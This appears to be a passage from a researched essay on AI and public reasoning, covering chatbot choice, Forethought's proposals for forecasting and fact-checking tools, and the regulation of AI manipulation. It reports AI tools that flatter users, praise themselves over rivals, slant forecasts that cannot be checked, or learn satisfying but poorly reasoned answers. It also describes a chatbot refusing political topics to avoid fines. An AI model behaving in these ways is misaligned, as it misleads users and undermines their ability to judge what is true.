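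Letting people choose among systems takes power away from any one owner without giving it to an official. This works fairly well for chatbots, judging by how many American users ChatGPT lost in half a year. It may work less well for feeds. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. But on X, people who switched off the algorithm did not measurably change their views, perhaps because they still followed the accounts it had led them to.

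Users may also choose badly, since many prefer a chatbot that flatters them. A market with plenty of choice could protect a society against a single ruler but also move it closer to splitting into the rival groups Gooen imagines, each with an assistant that agrees with it.

### Tools for working out what is true

Forethought, where Hadshar works, wants people to build AI tools that improve public reasoning, such as forecasters and systems that track misinformation. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that the main obstacle is shifting from building these tools to getting people to trust the right ones. Many useful tools could run on today's models, but nobody has put in the work to build them. As AI systems take over more research and programming, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build powerful versions quickly.

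Forethought considers *trust lock-in* one of the two biggest risks. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted, so an early product can keep its lead even if better ones appear. Its maker might have a political agenda, but Forethought thinks it more likely that the tool would just be mediocre. Commercial incentives would then lead it to praise itself and disparage its rivals, for example when a user asked which fact-checker to use.

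The other risk is *epistemic misalignment*, in which a tool steers people away from the truth in ways they cannot detect. This is most likely where nobody can easily check the answers. For example, if developers train a tool on what users find helpful, it may learn to give explanations of fairness that satisfy users but are poorly reasoned.

The main protection Forethought proposes against trust lock-in is openness. Outsiders should be able to inspect how a tool reached its conclusions and measure how it behaves, so that they can settle disputes about which tools deserve trust. Since the organisations with the most money may not have the best motives, smaller ones could publish evaluations of the big companies' tools, which costs less than building their own. Forethought also advises people who worry about trust lock-in to start early, because the first tool will have an advantage and should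 come from someone who has thought about the problem.

Marchal and colleagues make overlapping proposals. They want AI sources to demonstrate their competence, make it possible for others to prove them wrong, and keep technical records of where information came from. They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's own resilience. Their employer, Google, is one of the companies that would have to meet these standards.

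Forecasting is the easiest of these tools to check, because forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. One simple score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. Suppose two tools forecast ten events, seven of which happen. A tool that gave every event a 70% chance would average 0.21, while one that gave every event a 95% chance would average 0.27. A renter could see from these scores that the second tool was overconfident, without understanding how either tool works.

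For this reason, Forethought worries less about epistemic misalignment in forecasting than in other uses, and expects a good track record to help persuade people to adopt the tools. It also suggests training models only on text from before a chosen date. Developers could then test forecasting methods on events after that date, whose outcomes the models could not know.

A tool's predictions are easiest to score when the outcome is known within months, but success on these would not show how well the tool could predict the effects of a rent cap over 20 years. A council would have to choose its policy long before it could check such a forecast.

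Some forecasts can never be checked. In Hadshar's story, the president never blocked Apex's merger, so nobody found out whether blocking it would have caused the predicted economic collapse. A company could build an excellent record on forecasts that can be checked, then use the trust it earned to slant its forecasts about policies that nobody then tries. Forethought also notes that a forecaster everyone believed could make its own predictions come true, but it does not expect this to become a serious problem for a long time.

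Fact-checking is riskier than forecasting because there is no comparable way to score its accuracy. Forethought warns that a tool most people trusted to settle what is true would have enormous influence, and would be very hard to replace if that trust turned out to be misplaced. Building such a tool currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which Forethought thinks responsible groups are more likely to have. Once it takes mainly computing power, irresponsible groups will be able to build one just as easily.

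### Who should decide what counts as manipulation?

Supporters of public rules point out that customers cannot punish manipulation they don't notice, and that a company can abandon its own rules whenever it likes, as OpenAI did when it stopped tracking persuasion. Laws can also make companies pay attention to a problem, which is probably why manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's documents. Some campaigners think the existing laws are too weak. The European Partnership for Democracy wants the guidelines to address elections explicitly, and interface wants the Commission to revise them as research on AI persuasion improves.

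Opponents fear that the power to stop manipulation will become a power over political speech. Governments have an interest in what people believe about them, and some already use their authority over AI companies to influence their models' output. The opponents' best-known example is Romania's annulled election. In Munich in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance argued that a democracy was not very strong to begin with if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign digital advertising could destroy it. Supporters of the annulment reply that voters are not choosing freely if a hidden campaign has decided which candidate they see. The experiments on feeds and advertising give some support to Vance's doubt that such campaigns change many votes, but they cannot show what happened in Romania.

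Rules can also suppress speech that they do not forbid. Suppose a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €3.5 billion for breaking the ban on manipulation. If its lawyers see a one-in-a-thousand chance that answering political questions in a small country would lead to the maximum fine, the expected cost is €3.5 million. If those answers earn the company only €1 million, it will save money by having its chatbot refuse to discuss politics there. Citizens would lose a source of information even though no official had asked the company to withhold it.

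The danger of a rule depends largely on what officials must decide to enforce it. For a labelling rule, they must decide whether a machine made something, and for a data-access rule, whether researchers received the data they were entitled to. A ban on false claims about rent caps would require officials to settle questions that economists still argue about. A regulator that limited the accuracy of AI advice, as Acemoglu and colleagues recommend based on their model of knowledge collapse, would need even wider powers, because it would control how well informed everyone's decisions could be.

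Even modest rules can be dangerous if the people enforcing them abuse them. An official who vets researchers, for example, can reject those who criticize the government. Even a well-meaning government will eventually hand its powers to a successor, which may have worse intentions. Supporters of a rule should therefore ask whether they would accept it if their opponents enforced it.

Leaving manipulation unregulated would not by itself protect a country from censorship. Montesinos silenced Baruch Ivcher's television channel in Peru by using an ordinary rule on foreign ownership, with the help of a compliant judge. Independent courts might have stopped him, and they would also be the main protection against an official who misused a law on manipulation.
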